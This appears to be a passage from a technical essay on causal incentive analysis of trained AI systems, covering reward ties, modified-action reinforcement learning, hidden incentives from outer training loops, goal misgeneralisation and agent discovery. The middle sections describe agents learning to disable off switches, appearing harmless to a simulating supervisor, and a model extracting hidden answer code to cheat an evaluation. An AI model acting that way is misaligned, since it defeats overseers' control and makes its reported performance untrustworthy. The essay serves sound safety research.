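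Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, studies this kind of instability in reinforcement learning, with language models as the main application. Let γ be the discount factor, the number by which a reward's weight is multiplied for each step it is delayed. Xu shows that if the reward for every action in every state changes by at most ε, the best value attainable after any action changes by at most ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, a change of 0.001 in the reward changes these values by at most 0.01.

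There is no such guarantee for the optimal policy itself. If each state has a single best action, and still does after any small change to the reward, the optimal policy changes smoothly. If two actions tie, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make either of them the only optimal choice. To prove this, Xu raises the value of one tied action by ε and works backwards to a reward function that would produce the new values. That function differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε, so the change in reward can be as small as we like, but the optimal policy must now always choose the favoured action. The policy still jumps if it chooses at random among tied actions. With two tied actions, the probability of choosing the favoured one goes from a half to 1.

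Xu argues that ties are common when developers train language models, because many rewards depend only on the final answer, so any line of reasoning that reaches the right answer earns the same reward. Suppose a user asks for an answer in a particular format, and the reward doesn't depend on format. Some optimal policy ignores the request, so there is no response incentive on the request. If a correct answer is possible in any format, adding a bonus of 0.001 for using the requested format makes every optimal policy follow the request.

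Xu writes that a small bonus of this kind can make a model's behaviour "snap" to the preferred style, which is true of the optimal policy. But a policy that ignores the request loses at most 0.001 per answer, and training could easily stop before correcting such a small loss.

A response incentive can appear or disappear abruptly as rewards change, but its regret margin grows from zero or shrinks to zero gradually. In a model with one decision, if no reward changes by more than ε, the expected utility of every policy changes by at most ε. The best score overall and the best score without responding to the variable therefore each change by at most ε, so the margin, which is the difference between them, changes by at most 2ε. Reporting a margin of 0.001 gives a much better idea of what training might do than reporting only that the incentive exists.

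Some evidence suggests that trained models are also sensitive to small changes. Xu trained a 72-billion-parameter model on prompts about safety, human values and general topics, with a separate reward model for each. Two training runs on the same data differed only in a "slight" modification to the safety reward model, yet the resulting models performed quite differently on a range of safety and human-value benchmarks. Removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data also made a large difference.

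These results are weaker evidence for the theory than Xu takes them to be. The account of the experiment omits the size of the "slight" modification. Xu also acknowledges that the theory concerns the true optimum, whereas practical training methods are noisy enough that results vary between runs. The experiment suggests that training can be sensitive to the reward, but it does not show that the optimal policy jumped.

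One of Xu's examples of a useful tie-breaker raises a similar problem. In it, Aggarwal and Welleck reward a model for correct answers and subtract 0.0003 for each token by which its reasoning misses a target length. A correct answer earns 1, and missing the target by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3. A penalty of that size could change the model's behaviour even when its options are not otherwise tied.

Developers often add an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices random. Xu proves that this makes the optimal policy for the modified objective change smoothly with the reward. In a single decision, that policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(value/α), where α sets the size of the bonus. If the recommender has α = 0.05 and the neutral post's click rate rises from 0.64 to 0.66, the share of polarising posts falls from about 55% to about 45%. The optimal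 policy without the bonus would switch from always showing the polarising post to never showing it.

This smoothness means that a correct incentive analysis can fail to describe the trained policy. When the neutral post's click rate is 0.66, it is the only optimal choice for clicks, and the analyst correctly reports no instrumental control incentive on opinion. Yet the policy trained with the bonus shows the polarising post 45% of the time, and that post shifts the opinion of everyone who sees it. The policy's regret, measured in clicks, is less than 0.005. A diagram that lists only clicks describes a different objective from the one the developers trained on, though the analyst could include the bonus in the model's utility.

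Developers also commonly penalise a model for diverging from its base model. Xu points out that this acts as a tie-breaker too, favouring whichever optimal policy is closest to the base model. If the base model already favoured polarising posts, the trained recommender may go on showing them even when click rates don't favour them.

Safety sometimes depends entirely on which optimal policy a system learns. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers a system that answers questions about things its developers can't check. The developers want it to report its beliefs honestly, but it might instead learn to give the answers that human evaluators would judge to be true. The paper proves that a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce a system that does the latter, even if every evaluation during training is correct. Assuming greater capability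 would not rule this out, because the dishonest system is already optimal.

### Comparing the strength of incentives

The framework's graphs do not measure how strong an incentive is. In the 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues write that their results "will not help with subtler comparisons, such as the relative strength of different incentives". In their later post, they add that graphical analysis can show only whether an agent has an incentive to respond, and they leave quantifying an agent's degree of influence to future work.

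Even with all the numbers filled in, it isn't obvious what "strength" should mean. Three recommenders with the same diagram, and with click rates again invented for illustration, show how reasonable measures can disagree:

| | Recommender A | Recommender B | Recommender C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on polarising post, opinion shifted | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Clicks on polarising post, opinion unchanged | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
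| Clicks on neutral post | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Effect through opinion under the optimal policy | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Regret of always showing the neutral post | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Best score lost if posts could not shift opinions | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

All three have an instrumental control incentive on opinion. If strength is measured by the gap in the definition, A and B have equally strong incentives, and C's is a tenth as strong. But B loses only one click in a hundred by always showing the neutral post, so a training run could easily settle on that policy. C would lose five in a hundred, so training would push it much more strongly towards the polarising post.

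That reason has very little to do with opinions. If C's posts could not change anyone's mind, the polarising post would still get four more clicks per hundred than the neutral one. Rewarding C for the clicks that users with their original opinions would have made removes the incentive to influence opinion, just as it does for A and B. The neutral post then becomes optimal in A and B, but the optimal policy in C still shows everyone the polarising post, and their opinions shift exactly as before.

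## Checking what the training method learns

The suboptimal policies discussed so far arise when training moves towards the optimal policy but stops short of it. Some learning algorithms converge on a policy that is far from optimal in the environment that supplied their data, and more training brings them closer to that suboptimal policy. An analyst can model that environment correctly, specify the right objective and still predict the wrong behaviour, because the algorithm has in effect solved a different decision problem.

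### Four algorithms under one supervisor

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies systems whose actions may change before they take effect. A supervisor may override a car that is about to leave the road, or a damaged motor may carry out commands badly. The standard model of reinforcement learning, the *Markov decision process*, consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. It leaves out such changes because it assumes that the environment receives whatever action the policy picks.

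Their *modified-action Markov decision process* adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the environment receives action a in state s when the policy is π. With no modification, this equals π(a | s), the probability that the policy picks a. Since the function takes the whole policy as input, it can also describe a supervisor who tests the policy in simulation before letting it act.

If modifications reduce reward, a learned policy might avoid them. It might steer towards states where modifications are less likely, for example by disabling an off switch, which Langlois and Everitt call an *adversarial state incentive*. Or the policy might take a form that doesn't trigger modifications, for example by looking acceptable to an overseer, which they call an *adversarial policy incentive*. In both cases, the policy depends on the modification rule, so there is a response incentive on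 that rule.

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the objectives behind these algorithms all have the same optimal policies. Langlois and Everitt prove that the objectives can have different optimal policies when the agent's actions are modified.

*Evolution strategies* try out whole policies and move towards those that collect the most reward. They use no information about what happens along the way, so a modification's effect on total reward influences which policies they favour, just as any other effect on reward would. They move towards the optimal policy for the environment as it is, including the supervisor, and both adversarial incentives are possible.

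After every step, *Q-learning* moves its reward estimate for the action that the environment received towards

reward + γ × (highest estimate in the next state)

If a supervisor turns a risky action into a stop, the loss lowers the estimate for stopping but does not change the estimate for the risky action. The update is also calculated as if the system will be free to take the best action in the next state. If training keeps trying every action in every state, the estimates converge to the correct values for an environment with no modifications. The resulting policy behaves as if there were no supervisor, so neither adversarial incentive arises.

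*Sarsa* uses the estimate for one particular next action instead of the highest estimate in the next state, and its two variants here differ in which action they use. *Virtual Sarsa* draws the next action from the policy and converges to the same values as Q-learning. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action that the environment received. Its estimates therefore reflect future interruptions, but it still chooses its current action as if nobody could override it, so it can learn to avoid a supervisor but not to look acceptable to one. It may also have no stable solution to converge to. In a small example from the paper, an action looks best until the policy always chooses it, and then it looks bad.

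To test the theory, Langlois and Everitt built an environment in which an agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real, and 10% of the time gets the opposite of what it chose. The reward function has a flaw that the agent can exploit. In the real task, completing the work earns 2 and exploiting the flaw earns 3. In simulation, they earn 0 and 1. Whenever the agent reaches the real task, a supervisor simulates its policy and aborts the task, with a penalty of 3, if the simulated policy exploits the flaw.

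Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The average rewards below are calculated from the environment's rules, without the random exploration that training adds.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In the real task | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
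| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| For comparison: always honest | Real | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

Q-learning's policy has a regret of 5.3 in this environment. If someone removed the supervisor, the same policy would average 2.8, the best possible score, and its regret would be 0. Longer training would not have helped. Early in training, Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa completed the real task and earned close to 2 because of how the programs broke ties, but they then learned policies that earned less.

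An analyst who assumed optimality would have predicted the policy that evolution strategies found, which completes the task as intended only in simulation. Langlois and Everitt consider the policy from Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite its low reward, because it makes the flaw in the reward function obvious to the supervisor.

Ignoring modifications isn't always desirable in a policy. Langlois and Everitt also used two grid worlds designed by Leike and colleagues. In one, the agent can disable an off switch on the way to its goal. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves become random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky.

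A designer can get both right by choosing what the learner counts as its action. If training recorded the move the drunken agent chose rather than the move it actually made, drunkenness would become part of the environment, and Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky. Virtual Sarsa is "on-policy", meaning that it learns about the policy it is currently following, yet it behaves like Q-learning, which learns about a different policy. This rules out Leike and colleagues' guess that the difference lay in whether an algorithm is on-policy.

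The convergence proofs cover algorithms that keep a table of estimates, and one further experiment gives reason not to extend them to other algorithms by analogy. An agent chooses among three options with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the modification favours whichever options the policy makes least likely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always choose the option with reward 1 and average −0.46, while evolution strategies average 0.55. REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, divides its choices almost equally between the options with rewards of 1 and 0. It averages −0.54, although choosing at random among all three would average 0. Langlois and Everitt leave explaining its behaviour precisely to future work. This gap matters because developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods.

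For an incentive analysis, the diagram to examine is that of the problem the algorithm solves. Langlois and Everitt's diagram for Q-learning has no arrow from the modification rule to the actions, although the rule does affect the actions in the environment. (Kenton and colleagues later redrew the example with mechanism variables.)

### Adding an outer loop

Developers usually tune a learning algorithm's settings, compare several runs and keep the best, and any of these steps can change what the final system learns. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* for systems that can change their own future inputs. For example, a recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can score better by improving its predictions or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict.

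Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would raise performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would acquire the behaviour more often than chance. It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*. They observe that the 2019 work on influence diagrams addresses only which incentives are present. Their notion of presence is looser than the definitions in that framework, but the distinction still applies there.

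They devised two "unit tests", tasks so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals. In the supervised test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so its best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and is trivial to predict. The inflated prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces the error later.

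The reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting pays 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so the learner should consider only the current round and defect. Cooperation counts as failure because it means training has favoured an effect on the future that it was supposed to disregard.

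Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and at regular intervals overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. They did not change the reward or the discount factor. With large populations, the learners often failed the tests, and they failed more often when the intervals were short.

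A longer horizon is part of the explanation. A learner that gives up reward earlier in an interval can score higher at the end, when the outer loop selects which learners to copy. To isolate this effect, Krueger and colleagues replaced the outer loop with one that used REINFORCE to maximise total reward over the interval. Learners then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step.

Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even with one-step intervals. Krueger and colleagues give an example with five cooperating learners, one of which switches to defecting. The defector earns 0.5 on the next step, and the outer loop copies it over a cooperator. One step later, the copy earns 0.5 but the original earns −0.5, because it is now playing against its own defection. The outer loop therefore overwrites the original with the copy, and defection never spreads to the other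 three.

In this example, the outer loop benefits from a correlation between a learner's successive actions. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, so it scores well now. Q-learning sometimes failed the test for a similar reason, even without an outer loop. It usually repeats its last action, so the rewards it records are mainly 0 for cooperating after cooperation and −0.5 for defecting after defection. In 10 of 30 runs it cooperated most of the time, and the behaviour persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. These runs needed a contrived start, with a false memory of a bad defection and a first round that followed cooperation. Without it, Q-learning always learned to defect.

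If the utility is the current reward and each action is a separate decision, no path leads from the action through the next state to utility, and the analyst correctly reports no instrumental control incentive on that state. Adding an outer loop that scores whole intervals creates such a path, so a diagram of the outer loop would have shown the problem. But no diagram of separate actions would show the problem in the Q-learning runs, where the current action doesn't affect the current reward through the state.

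Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Showing an article makes users more interested in its topic, and users return more often if they like what they see. The recommender learns only to predict which article a user will select. Over 20 trials, population-based training made it more accurate, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%. Below that, population-based training led to less change than ordinary training.

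This environment is designed so that articles change users, so the experiment can't show that real recommenders change them. Its results also depend on a roughly even initial mix of users, and on the user base changing faster than users' interests. The experiment does show that an outer loop can increase an existing effect without anyone changing the objective.

### Scoring well in training for the wrong reason

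A trained policy can also score almost perfectly in training while pursuing something other than the utility in the diagram. In *goal misgeneralisation*, such a policy remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco et al. and Shah et al. demonstrated this in reinforcement learning systems in 2022. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) gives conditions under which it can happen.

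In a variant of the icy maze, for example, the mouse can see which square holds the cheese before it chooses. During training, the cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. A mouse that always heads for the cheese succeeds with probability 0.75, and one that always goes right succeeds with probability 0.70, so going right has a regret of only 0.05. If the cheese is on the left nine times out of ten after training, heading for the cheese still succeeds with probability 0.75, but going right succeeds with probability 0.30, so its regret rises to 0.45.

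The cheese's location has a response incentive here, but the regret margin is only 0.05. If the cheese had been on the right in 99% of training episodes, the margin would have been 0.005, and ordinary training could easily have produced a policy that ignores the cheese's location.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version. They call a situation *distinguishing* if some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls short by more than C on the true goal. All scores are between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of distinguishing situations in training and β their share after deployment. In every other training situation, any policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.

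If α ≤ ε, then some policy scores within ε of the best in training, pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment, and falls short on the true goal by more than βC. Its training score stays within ε of the best because a policy can lose at most 1 in each distinguishing situation, so it loses at most α on average.

The theorem shows only that a near-optimal training score can't exclude this policy, not that training will find it. Which policy training finds depends on the learner's inductive biases, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out. In their experiments, agents in grid worlds did misgeneralise when trained on situations drawn at random from a fixed distribution.

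They also trained agents on situations that an adversary chose to maximise regret. In theory, a policy that comes within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of optimal after deployment. The adversarial methods reduced misgeneralisation in experiments but did not eliminate it. The approach assumes that developers can create the distinguishing situations and reward the right behaviour in them.

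That assumption may fail for the question-answering systems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If honest and dishonest systems earn the same reward throughout training, α is 0, and even a policy with no regret may be dishonest.

### Does a trained system pursue reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) denies that reinforcement learning generally produces systems that pursue reward. Turner calls a system a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing it without reward.

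The argument starts from the idea that reward adjusts a network during training so that certain actions become more likely in certain situations. Suppose a person rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led the robot to pick up the rubbish. If the robot later learns what the button does, it still has no particular reason to seize the button, because training has never strengthened computations aimed at the button.

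Some algorithms provably converge to a policy that maximises reward, but Turner points out that the proofs require the learner to explore everything. He argues that a real-world system that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Q-learning's convergence in the modified-action setting also depends on exploring everything.

Another reply, which Turner disputes, is that training should produce systems that seek reward because it selects for high reward. Turner argues that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object in training, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for reaching the goal. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly care about other things.

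Turner limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. He accepts that the choice of algorithm might matter and notes that he hasn't analysed language models trained with reinforcement learning after pretraining. According to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagreed and argued that reward is the optimisation target for a broad range of algorithms. A commenter under Turner's essay agreed that learned policies probably don't purely optimise anything, but pointed out that deep reinforcement learning typically uses gradient descent to find policies that earn a lot of reward.

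Langlois and Everitt's results give some support to both sides. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward in the supervised task, while three other algorithms converged on policies that earned much less. But they studied which policy an algorithm converges to, whereas Turner is mainly concerned with what drives that policy once it has formed.

An incentive analyst can accept much of Turner's argument, because the definitions don't depend on what a system values. If every optimal recommender affects clicks through users' opinions, that is true whether its internal workings represent clicks, outrage or something with no name. In their 2023 post, Everitt and colleagues list the learning algorithm and the system's interface with its environment as influences on behaviour besides incentives, and Turner's robot is an example of the learning algorithm's influence.

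If incentives are one influence among several, as this reply says, then anyone who predicts behaviour from them needs a reason to think they outweigh the others in that case, and the diagram doesn't provide one.

The same post gives an example of the opposite mismatch, much like Carey's Q-learning example. In an *actor-critic* system, an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The actor has no instrumental control incentive on the state under the single-decision definition, but it behaves as if it were trying to control the state because the critic learns to predict actual reward.

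### Current models and their scores

Recent models do exploit their scoring, so Turner's argument is not a reason to dismiss warnings about systems that do this. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on its attempt to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the evaluation or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

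| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The highest is nearly seven working weeks. The lowest is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of its informative long tasks, so the model must have attempted to cheat in every run of those tasks.

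GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had evaluated with the same software. METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions can influence cheating, so it may partly explain the rate. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR reports that this didn't change its conclusions.

A causal diagram of such an evaluation would show two routes from the model's submission to its score, one through a working solution and one through flaws in the scoring. The graphical criterion flags both. GPT-5.6 Sol used the second route often enough to make its score nearly meaningless, so an analyst who had warned about that route would have been right.

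The results don't show that the model pursues reward in Turner's sense. METR observed how the model behaved in tests, not how OpenAI had rewarded it in training. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* points out that one common meaning of "reward hacking" involves the trained model, the reward it was trained on and the reward its developers intended, so no one can identify it from the model alone.

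Turner's account is also consistent with the results. If the model was regularly rewarded when tests passed, training may have strengthened a tendency to make tests pass by any available means. To tell whether the model has this tendency or is pursuing reward, someone would have to make it choose between passing the tests and receiving the reward. A developer whose immediate problem is unreliable test scores would need to fix the tests in the same way under either explanation.

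### Questions to ask about a training set-up

Before applying a diagram to a system, an analyst should ask what the system's training optimises, including any bonuses and penalties, and which action is credited with the reward. Suppose the recommender learns by Q-learning and a moderation filter sometimes replaces the post it chose with another. If the training log records the post the user saw, the recommender learns to choose posts as if there were no filter. If the log records the post the recommender chose, the recommender can learn which posts get past the filter.

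It also matters whether monitoring results feed back into training. METR welcomes OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning), because such training could pressure the model to conceal its intentions. METR adds that it might worry more about a future model with fewer visible faults, since that model may have learned to evade detection.

The next step is to establish the horizon of every loop that selects among policies. Suppose a polarising post changes a user's opinion only from the next visit onwards, so that its click probability is 0.55 on the first visit and 0.65 on each later one, while a neutral post's is always 0.60. Training on single clicks from new users favours the neutral post. Over ten visits, however, a recommender that always shows the polarising post averages 6.40 clicks per user, compared with 6.00 for one that always shows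 the neutral post.

If a company trains several recommenders on single clicks and keeps the one that gets the most clicks per user over ten visits, it has added an outer loop with a longer horizon, though the people involved may not think of this as training. Automatic tuning, A/B tests and choosing which saved version to deploy can all have the same effect.

The analyst can also check, for each unwanted route to utility in the diagram, how often the training data included cases where taking that route scored worse than doing the intended task. Multiplying that frequency by the average loss in those cases gives the regret of a policy that gets only those cases wrong. For the mouse that always goes right, the regret is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If training usually leaves at least that much regret, a good average score is little evidence of what the policy does in those cases, and someone will have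 to test it on them directly.

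## Identifying agents by experiment

An incentive analysis usually starts from a diagram in which someone has labelled one node as the decision and another as the utility. If those labels are wrong, the conclusions can be wrong too, even if the analyst applies the criteria correctly. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues replace the labelling with an experiment. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently, and they give an algorithm that tests for this adaptation and draws the diagram from the results.

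A firm that sets prices to maximise profit counts as an agent, because it would set different prices if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly does not count, because a wider pipe would not change the rock. An earlier definition by Orseau and colleagues, based on how well an objective compresses a description of a system's behaviour, may wrongly include the rock because it depends only on what the system actually does. The clockwork mouse also fails the new test, because it still turns right when someone moves the cheese.

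An experimenter can see that a policy has changed without knowing whether it was ever optimal, which makes this approach attractive to anyone worried about the optimality assumption. However, the proof that the algorithm draws the right diagram still relies on that assumption.

### Mechanism variables

The maze has three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a *mechanism variable* for each, which represents the rule that determines it. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule. The mechanism for the position is the probability that the mouse moves as it chose (0.75), and the mechanism for getting the cheese is the probability that the cheese is in the right square (0.9).

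A *mechanism intervention* changes one of these rules early enough for the mouse to adapt, so it is a pre-policy intervention. For example, the mouse might go through the maze thousands of times, learning from earlier trials, on ice that the experimenter has altered for every trial. The experimenter then measures the new decision rule by watching many trials once the learning has settled. (A perfect measurement would take infinitely many.)

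A commenter on Kenton and colleagues' forum post doubted that anyone could objectively divide a physical system's variables into ordinary variables and mechanisms. One author replied that they should have drawn more attention to an appendix, which derives the division from a repeated game. In the appendix's example, a learner called a bandit repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. Its decision rule in round two depends on the option and reward in round one, and that reward depends on the reward mechanism. If the modeller drops the first round's option and reward, the graph then has a direct arrow from the reward mechanism to the later decision rule. Merging the two rounds gives a graph with one decision rule, one reward mechanism and an arrow between them.

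### Finding the arrows

To test for an arrow from one variable to another, the experimenter fixes all the other variables, changes the first and checks whether the probabilities of the second change. Kenton and colleagues call this *leave-one-out* discovery, because the experimenter intervenes on every variable except the second. It works even if the mechanisms form a loop, as they can when two agents respond to each other.

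In the original maze, choosing right is worth 0.70 and choosing left 0.30. Suppose the ice becomes more slippery, so that the mouse moves in its chosen direction with probability only 0.25. Choosing right is then worth 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, and choosing left is worth 0.70. An optimal mouse switches from right to left, which reveals an arrow from the ice to the decision rule. Moving the cheese reveals another arrow in the same way.

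The intervention has to be large enough to change the mouse's choice. If the mouse moved in its chosen direction with probability 0.60, choosing right would still be worth 0.58 and the mouse would not switch. The other variables also have to stay fixed. If the experimenter reversed the ice and moved the cheese at the same time, choosing right would be worth 0.70 again, and the experiment would reveal neither arrow. The algorithm therefore tries every setting of the other variables.

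### From arrows to a diagram

An optimal mouse adapts to both the ice and the cheese, but the ice matters to it only because it affects whether the mouse gets the cheese. To tell which of the two is the mouse's goal, the experimenter cuts links in the maze, lets the mouse learn about the cut, and repeats the tests.

Suppose the experimenter hands out cheese by coin toss, regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to care about the ice and stops adapting to it. A variable matters to the mouse for its own sake if the mouse would still adapt to it after all its downstream effects were removed. Getting the cheese meets this condition because nothing in the maze is downstream of it.

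The experimenter also checks that the adaptation has a purpose. If the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, moving the cheese gives the mouse no reason to choose differently, so an optimal mouse stops responding to the cheese too. An arrow that passes both checks is a *terminal* edge. The arrow from the cheese mechanism to the decision rule is terminal, unlike the arrow from the ice.

The terminal edges then determine each variable's role in the diagram. A variable is a decision if its mechanism has an incoming terminal edge, and a utility if its mechanism has an outgoing one. All other variables are part of the environment. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal edges connect them. This procedure recovers the maze's original diagram, and it produces a diagram with no agents for a plain chain of physical causes.

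Kenton and colleagues also give an algorithm for the opposite conversion. It uses d-separation to work out which mechanisms an agent's best response could depend on, so an analyst can test an existing diagram. If the diagram implies that a system should adapt to a certain change, but retraining under that change never alters the policy, either the diagram is wrong or the system does not best-respond.

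The labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether the thermometer reads correctly. With all three in the graph, the blueprint is the decision and the correct reading is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, or the utility if the modeller leaves out the correct reading instead.

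Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that judging whether a system is an agent requires first choosing where its boundary lies, which causal variables to use, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. They describe the argument as purely philosophical so far, and do not settle how to make these choices.

### What the correctness theorem assumes

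Kenton and colleagues prove that their method recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. Assumption 2 is the most demanding for trained systems. It requires every agent to play a best response in every decision context, whatever mechanism interventions the experimenter makes. Assumption 3 requires stable tie-breaking, which means that each agent ranks its possible decision rules in a fixed order and uses the first optimal one, so it never switches arbitrarily between equally good rules.

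With this method, the modeller no longer has to specify the agent or its goals, but the optimality assumption becomes stronger. The incentive definitions require an optimal policy only in the model under analysis, while the experiment requires the agent to find a new optimal policy in every altered model. These models include mazes useful only for the experiment, such as one where the mouse's choice has no effect on its position.

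Later work has continued to focus on best responses. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) draws an arrow from a mechanism to a decision rule if and only if the best response depends on that mechanism. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), however, allows decision rules to depend on other mechanisms more generally.

Assumption 5 requires extensive control over the environment. The experimenter must be able to make each variable any deterministic function of its direct causes, so that, for example, the mouse always slips on the ice or never does. Under Assumption 4, only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.

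Assumption 1 requires a path from each decision to a utility of the same agent and requires the causal paths to keep different agents separate. Kenton and colleagues give two cases that violate it. In the first, a robot helps a human and both have the same utility, so the algorithm assigns all their decisions to one agent. In the second, the first agent's choice affects the second agent's utility but not its own, while the second agent's choice affects the first agent's utility. The first agent can still affect its own utility through its decision rule, because the second agent adapts to that rule. The algorithm does not detect this influence and labels the first agent's decision and utility as ordinary variables.

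Kenton and colleagues ask which agents would learn to exploit such a route. Evolution strategies learned to exploit a similar one in Langlois and Everitt's supervised task, where the learned policy scored well because it looked harmless to a supervisor who simulated it. In a related case, someone predicts an agent's choice. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) represents this with an arrow from the agent's decision rule to the mechanism behind the prediction.

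Under weaker conditions, the algorithm still finds every real decision, but it may also label other variables as decisions. These conditions require that the experimenter can make changes that alter the agent's *optimal* policy, and that the agent can respond to those changes.

### Imperfect learners in the maze

Kenton and colleagues don't analyse learners that fall short of a best response. The cases below are invented for illustration, and none of the arithmetic comes from their paper. "Reversed ice" means the mouse moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.25.

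| Mouse | Chooses right on ordinary ice | Chooses right on reversed ice | Arrow from the ice to the decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 100% | 0% | Found |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 60% | 40% | Found, given enough choices |
| Switches only for a gain above 0.5 | 100% | 100% | Missed, unless the ice changes more |
| Credits reward to the move it made | 100% | 100% | Missed, however the ice changes |

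The softmax mouse picks each direction with probability proportional to exp(value/temperature). It never plays a best response, and its regret is 0.16 on either kind of ice. But if the experimenter records 100 independent choices on each kind, a standard test at the 5% level will detect the difference in the mouse's choices about four times in five. At temperature 10, the mouse chooses right 51% of the time on ordinary ice and 49% on reversed ice, and it would take nearly 10,000 choices on each to detect the difference as reliably.

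The algorithm would get the softmax mouse's whole diagram right if it had exact probabilities. The mouse changes its behaviour only when the difference in value between its options changes. It therefore responds to the ice and the cheese, and it stops responding when the experimenter cuts the relevant link. For a single decision, the proof that the algorithm adds no false arrows holds even if the mouse doesn't always choose the best option, as long as its choice probabilities depend only on the options' expected utilities.

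The reluctant mouse goes right and would gain only 0.40 by switching when the ice reverses, so it keeps going right. It would switch if it slipped more than about 81% of the time. Assumption 5 allows a change that large, but a real experimenter might not be able to make one. For instance, a company can't make its users completely immune to what they read.

Strong interventions can identify even agents that are far from optimal. Suppose the cheese is always on the right, and the experimenter compares ice that never makes the mouse slip with ice that always does. In each maze, one choice earns 1 and the other earns 0, so any mouse with regret below 0.5 in both mazes must choose differently between them. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt find a similar limit. As they loosen the bound on an agent's regret, some causal relations in its environment become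 impossible to identify from its policy.

The last mouse in the table credits each reward to the move it actually made, even if it chose a different one, much as Q-learning did in Langlois and Everitt's work. If it tries both squares often enough, it learns that moving right is worth 0.9 and moving left 0.1. The ice doesn't affect these estimates, so no change to the ice will make the mouse switch.

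This mouse also fails the check for a terminal edge. If a coin toss decides the mouse's position, its choice no longer affects anything, but the mouse still learns which square holds the cheese and changes its choice when the cheese moves. The edge from the cheese is therefore not terminal, and the algorithm finds no agent in the maze, even though on ordinary ice this mouse gets the cheese exactly as often as an optimal one.

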